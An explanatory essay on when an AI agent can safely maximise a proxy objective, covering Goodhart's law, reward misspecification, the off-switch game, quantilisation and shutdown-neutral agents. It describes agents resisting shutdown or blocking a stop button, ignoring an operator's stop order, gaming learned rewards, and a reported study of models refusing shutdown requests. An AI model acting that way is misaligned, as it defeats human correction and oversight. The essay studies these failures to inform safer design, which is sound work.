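An agent can satisfy every axiom and still maximise the wrong thing, because its utility function may be only a proxy for the objective it should serve, as "videos started" was a proxy for benefit to users. Designers often have to use a proxy because they can't write down everything they care about. Whether the agent should pick the option with the highest expected score depends on the proxy's errors and on how hard the agent searches for a high score.

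### Why the top-scoring option falls short

Suppose the parts agent has to choose one of 100 suppliers. It can't see a supplier's true value to the factory, only a score equal to the true value plus an error. Values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the 100 scores is about 3.55, but the supplier with that score is worth only about 1.77.

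A supplier can reach the top of the list by being good or by having a lucky error in its score. Since values and errors vary equally here, each accounts for half of the top score on average. The gap between the top score and that supplier's true value is known as the optimiser's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018), which credits the result to Smith and Winkler, notes that it occurs even when each option's estimate is unbiased. For example, a company that always invests in the project with the highest predicted return will, on average, earn less than it predicted.

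The curse is not a reason to stop maximising. A supplier picked at random is worth 0 on average, and even an agent that could see the true values would get only about 2.51. A wider search also helps. With 10,000 suppliers, the top score is about 5.45 and the chosen supplier is worth about 2.72.

The agent can correct its expectations by halving every score, which gives the best estimate of each supplier's value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such a correction removes the predictable shortfall but need not lead to a better choice. Halving leaves the ranking here unchanged, but correction matters more when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one supplier scores 3 and its error has a standard deviation of 1, while another scores 2.5 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimates are 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 and 2.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2, so the agent should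 choose the second. To correct the scores, the agent has to know how large the errors tend to be, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* argues that nobody can be certain of this in practice.

### When errors have heavy tails

Goodhart's law is a stronger claim, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model of a score as a goal plus an error, and finds that the damage from maximising the score depends mostly on how common extreme errors are.

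Suppose the suppliers' values still follow a normal distribution, but the error now exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. This error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Among 10,000 suppliers, the largest error will usually be over 100, while the best supplier's true value is only about 4. The top score therefore nearly always belongs to the supplier with the largest error, whose true value is on average hardly better than that of a supplier picked at random, and worse than what the agent would have got by comparing just two suppliers.

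El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm. If errors in the utility function have a heavier tail than the true goal, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores can go with worse results. In their worst case, extreme errors are most common among the worst options, and the harm has no limit.

Developers often try to limit the damage with a KL penalty, which discourages a tuned language model from moving far from the untuned one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this may not work if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the untuned model gives one worthless answer once in a million times, and a faulty grader scores that answer 10,000. If the tuned model gives it once in a thousand times, and its other answers are as good as before, the change adds about 10 to the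 expected reward but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence.

However, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided that value has no upper bound. They tested one small and one medium-sized reward model (a learned grader that scores a language model's answers) and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But they doubt that real errors are independent of the true value. For example, a program that fools its tests by exiting early gets a high score because it doesn't do the work. The test results also may not hold for newer graders or for rewards from other sources.

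### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can also fail because of where its errors lie, even if they are small. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning a reward function from people's choices don't distinguish between these motives, so they can assign reward to actions that people value only for their results.

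Their main example has three states, which we can adapt to the parts agent. While it waits for an order, it earns nothing, and an order arrives with a probability of 1% at each step. Loading the lorry costs 1 per step. Making the delivery earns 100, and the agent then goes back to waiting. The agent can also go on loading for as long as it likes. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for loading:

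| Policy | Average learned reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Load once, then deliver | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Keep loading forever | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward never makes a delivery, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends causes this failure if deliveries are valuable enough and orders rare enough. Potential shaping also rewards intermediate steps, but it doesn't cause this failure because the agent earns nothing extra by staying in a state.

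The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in an unrewarding state that leads to them. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of finishing the level. They also suggest that an AI therapist might keep a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder on short exercises forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

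### Maximising over uncertainty about the objective

A defender of expected utility can reply that these agents make an ordinary mistake about probability. They treat the proxy as certain when they should weight every objective their designers might have had by its probability. On this view, they should still maximise expected utility, but across all of those objectives.

An agent that is unsure of its objective and can learn nothing more about it behaves exactly as if its objective were the average of the possible ones. But the uncertainty matters if the agent can consult someone who knows more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

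Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who knows which it is | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that defers to a rational human never does worse than one that acts without asking or switches itself off, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human stops the robot only when the action is bad. Such a robot leaves its off switch alone because letting the human use it serves the robot's own objective.

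People make mistakes, however. If the human errs at rate e, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2, the value of acting, as long as e, the probability that the human is wrong, is below 0.4. In general, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, and p is at least one half, it should defer when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the human rarely makes a mistake when much is at stake, but the same trade-off appears. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not defer to the child and so should not offer an off switch.

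A robot that is too unsure of people's preferences will readily defer but can't tell which action is worth proposing, so making it as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the off switch, gather information, and then decide for itself.

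### When a confident agent stops deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can remove an agent's incentive to consult a human. A digital assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice is perfectly reliable, because she would refuse in the 10% of cases where the booking is bad for her. But she might mishear the question or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e is above about 1.2%.

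Rob still has no reason to avoid information, including Alice's answer, as long as it can ignore what it hears. Deferring, however, commits Rob to following the answer. An agent can therefore have an incentive to learn from people without having an incentive to obey them.

Neth adds that some agents would refuse free information. The proof that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule can prefer not to learn, because it gives extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it. An agent that suspects its own updating may go wrong can also have reason to refuse, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

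One could answer that Rob is right to book if it is more reliable than Alice. Neth accepts this when Rob's initial beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch model was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying reasonable beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard. The stakes also matter, because Alice can cancel a wrong hotel booking, but nobody could reverse a climate project that permanently turned the sky orange. Neth's argument shows that an agent's uncertainty does not guarantee safety, but not that uncertain agents would usually be unsafe, because Neth does not estimate how often real agents would refuse to defer.

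The difficulty is worse if the agent's initial beliefs exclude the true objective. Suppose the parts agent thinks that its operator might care about the number of parts or about punctuality, but assigns zero probability to her caring about a river beside the road. It finds a route that is best by both measures but that spills oil into the river. The agent is certain that the route is good, so p is 1, and any chance of human error makes it stop deferring. When she orders it to stop, it has to treat her order as a mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero, and each further objection lowers its estimate of her reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors of this kind to future work.

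### Choosing at random from the better options

Other proposals limit maximisation itself. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which an agent starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser would do so at most one time in 100,000. A maximiser would cause the disaster every time if the disastrous action had the highest score.

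The price is a lower average when the proxy is good. With 100 suppliers and normal errors, picking at random from the top ten gives a supplier worth about 1.22, compared with 1.77 for the top scorer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, though it does not concern quantilisers, suggests how selective an agent can afford to be. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal, they estimate that with heavy-tailed errors it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1):

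| Correlation between score and goal | Smallest safe fraction with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 49% |
| 0.99 | About 14% |
| 0.99995 | About 1% |

The limit is far less strict when errors are normally distributed. Under their approximation, an agent can select roughly the top two in 100 billion options at a correlation of 0.99. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, if errors are heavy-tailed enough, picking at random from the options above a threshold loses all its advantage as the threshold rises.

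The mathematical argument for quantilisation depends on ordinary actions being safe. If the starting set often includes harmful actions, the quantiliser may take them even more often. If the task requires an action no person would think of, the quantiliser probably won't find it. The risk also grows when an agent quantilises each step separately. Over six steps, choosing from the top 10% each time can make a particular sequence a million times more likely. Quantilising over whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the designer needs a set of ordinary plans to start from.

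### Agents that don't pay to run for longer

Some current AI agents keep working after people tell them to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work, mostly on programming tasks, to see how seven models responded. Some models verified that the request was authorised but still didn't comply, explicitly prioritising their unfinished work. The test can use any record of an agent's work, which makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

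Thornley's proposal would deal with this through preferential gaps. The agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so no improvement to a longer course can make it prefer that course to a shorter one. Thornley adds a condition that a competent agent should satisfy anyway: it doesn't give up anything to make one outcome more likely than another when it has no preference between them. For example, someone who is happy with any flavour of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that chooses the flavour.

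Suppose the operator wants to shut the parts agent down after one day, and the agent could spend the time it takes to deliver five parts on blocking the shutdown button:

| | Parts if it stops after day 1 | Parts if it stops after day 2 | Chance of reaching day 2 | Expected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 50 | 110 | 10% | 56 |
| Block the button | 45 | 105 | 90% | 99 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. At both lengths it gets five more parts by allowing shutdown, so it allows shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chances of being shut down at different times. The agent can therefore pursue goals effectively, and its designer doesn't have to get those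 goals exactly right to keep it from resisting shutdown.

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a course of the same length. Suppose each repetition is worth 0.9 times the one before. Over four runs, always choosing the long course earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while two long and two short courses earn 3.8. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random. In experiments, simple agents that moved around small grids learned to vary the length of their courses in this way and to pursue their goals effectively within each length.

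Those agents were much simpler than a language model that plans over many hours. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that agents will probably avoid shutdown in some new settings if they are equally likely to learn any reward function that fits their training. The argument assumes that agents maximise expected discounted reward, which Thornley's agents are not supposed to do, but it is still a good reason to test whether their lack of preference persists outside training.

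The agent might also resist shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. For example, it could build a warehouse on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. Thornley thinks such accidents are manageable if there are several ways to stop the agent. The problem is harder when an agent treats surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence that it is powerful and can deliver more parts. Blocking the button may then look better for the longer course, and the condition no longer rules it out. Thornley expects such agents to put little effort into resisting, but this is a prediction about their beliefs, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

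### Absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes forbidding AI systems from performing certain acts, whatever the benefits. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, something has most likely gone wrong with its goals, so a ban is a useful safeguard even if the system's designers can't find the fault. The ban doesn't require the system to believe anything false about how good the results would be.

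Like the lexicographic utility for shutdown, the rule gives duties priority over value. To avoid paralysis, Barrington's agent rounds the expected violation of its duties before comparing options, and uses expected value to break ties. The earlier agent always chose rail because road carried a one-in-a-million higher risk of disobedience. With rounding, it would treat both risks as zero and choose the route that delivers more parts. Rounding the expected violation works better than ignoring small probabilities, because the expected violation from a tiny chance of killing a billion people does not round to zero.

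The rule violates the independence axiom. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and who is permitted to take a 1% risk of killing. He is pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, firing would kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't fire if he knows that the chamber in place is loaded, or if he knows that it is empty. But if he doesn't know, his duty not to kill rounds to zero, and he should fire if enough lives are at stake. He may prefer not to check the gun, since learning that the loaded chamber is in place would stop him from saving the others.

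Barrington answers the money-pump objection by arguing that an agent with duties doesn't judge its acts only by their outcomes, so ending up with less value isn't always a failure by its own standard. The practical problems are more serious. If the agent rounds probabilities to the nearest 1%, it treats a shipment with a 0.4% risk of a violation as safe, yet 100 such shipments have about a 33% chance of at least one violation. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks.

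The proposal includes no experiments, but Barrington describes two ways to train such an agent. One is to punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good, such as giving a patient a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing him. The other is to let one part of the system propose plans and train another to veto dangerous ones. But the veto is only a proxy for what people want to forbid. A planner that searches many plans will tend to find those that the veto wrongly allows, so the optimiser's curse can recur through the veto's errors. Barrington acknowledges that the system will have an incentive to look for loopholes.

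### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for replacing an agent's target rather than limiting how the agent pursues it. People's preferences are often incomplete, change over time and depend on context, they argue, so a single reward function may be unable to capture even one person's values. In their view, learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. They propose that other systems follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone a system affects have a say in choosing its norms.

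The filing agent's norms might be to keep clients' papers separate, follow the office's system, and ask when a letter is ambiguous. It could rank folders within a task without a utility function that compares every outcome in the world. An assistant in a different office could follow different norms. This avoids having to combine everyone's preferences into one scale, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think would hide real disagreements about values.

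Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support this approach with philosophical arguments and present it as a research agenda. They accept that people will dispute which norms a system should follow, and recommend settling the disputes by agreement instead of adding up preferences. But someone still has to train the system to follow the agreed norms, and a score for how well an answer follows a norm can be wrong in the same ways as any other score. If the filing agent learns to write whatever a grader considers helpful, Goodhart's law applies even if the target is called a norm. The approach may still reduce the danger, because an agent with a limited role has fewer unusual ways to raise its score.

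### When is a proxy safe enough to maximise?

The first condition is that extreme proxy scores come more from the objective than from errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the case where the objective has a heavier tail than the error "benign", because optimising the proxy remains useful there. A designer can sometimes help by capping the proxy. For example, if no lorry can carry more than 120 parts, a prediction of 10,000 must be a mistake, so the designer can cap predictions at 120.

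The agent should choose among options like those on which people have tested the proxy. *Embedded Agency* warns that optimisers can, with little warning, behave very differently in new contexts. Tests on fixed data are also less informative about an agent that changes what it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions alter its user's tastes, and find that optimising the proxy can become harmful even in this simple setting. The agent should also be unable to tamper with its score or collect reward forever for an intermediate step.

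Finally, mistakes should be small or reversible, or someone who errs less often should be able to stop the agent. In the example with 100 suppliers, maximising gains about 0.55 more than picking at random from the top ten. If the worst mistake is a late delivery, with a loss of 5, the agent should maximise unless doing so raises the chance of that mistake by more than 11 percentage points. If the worst mistake would mean a loss of 1,000, the agent should maximise only if doing so raises the chance of that mistake by less than about one in 1,800.
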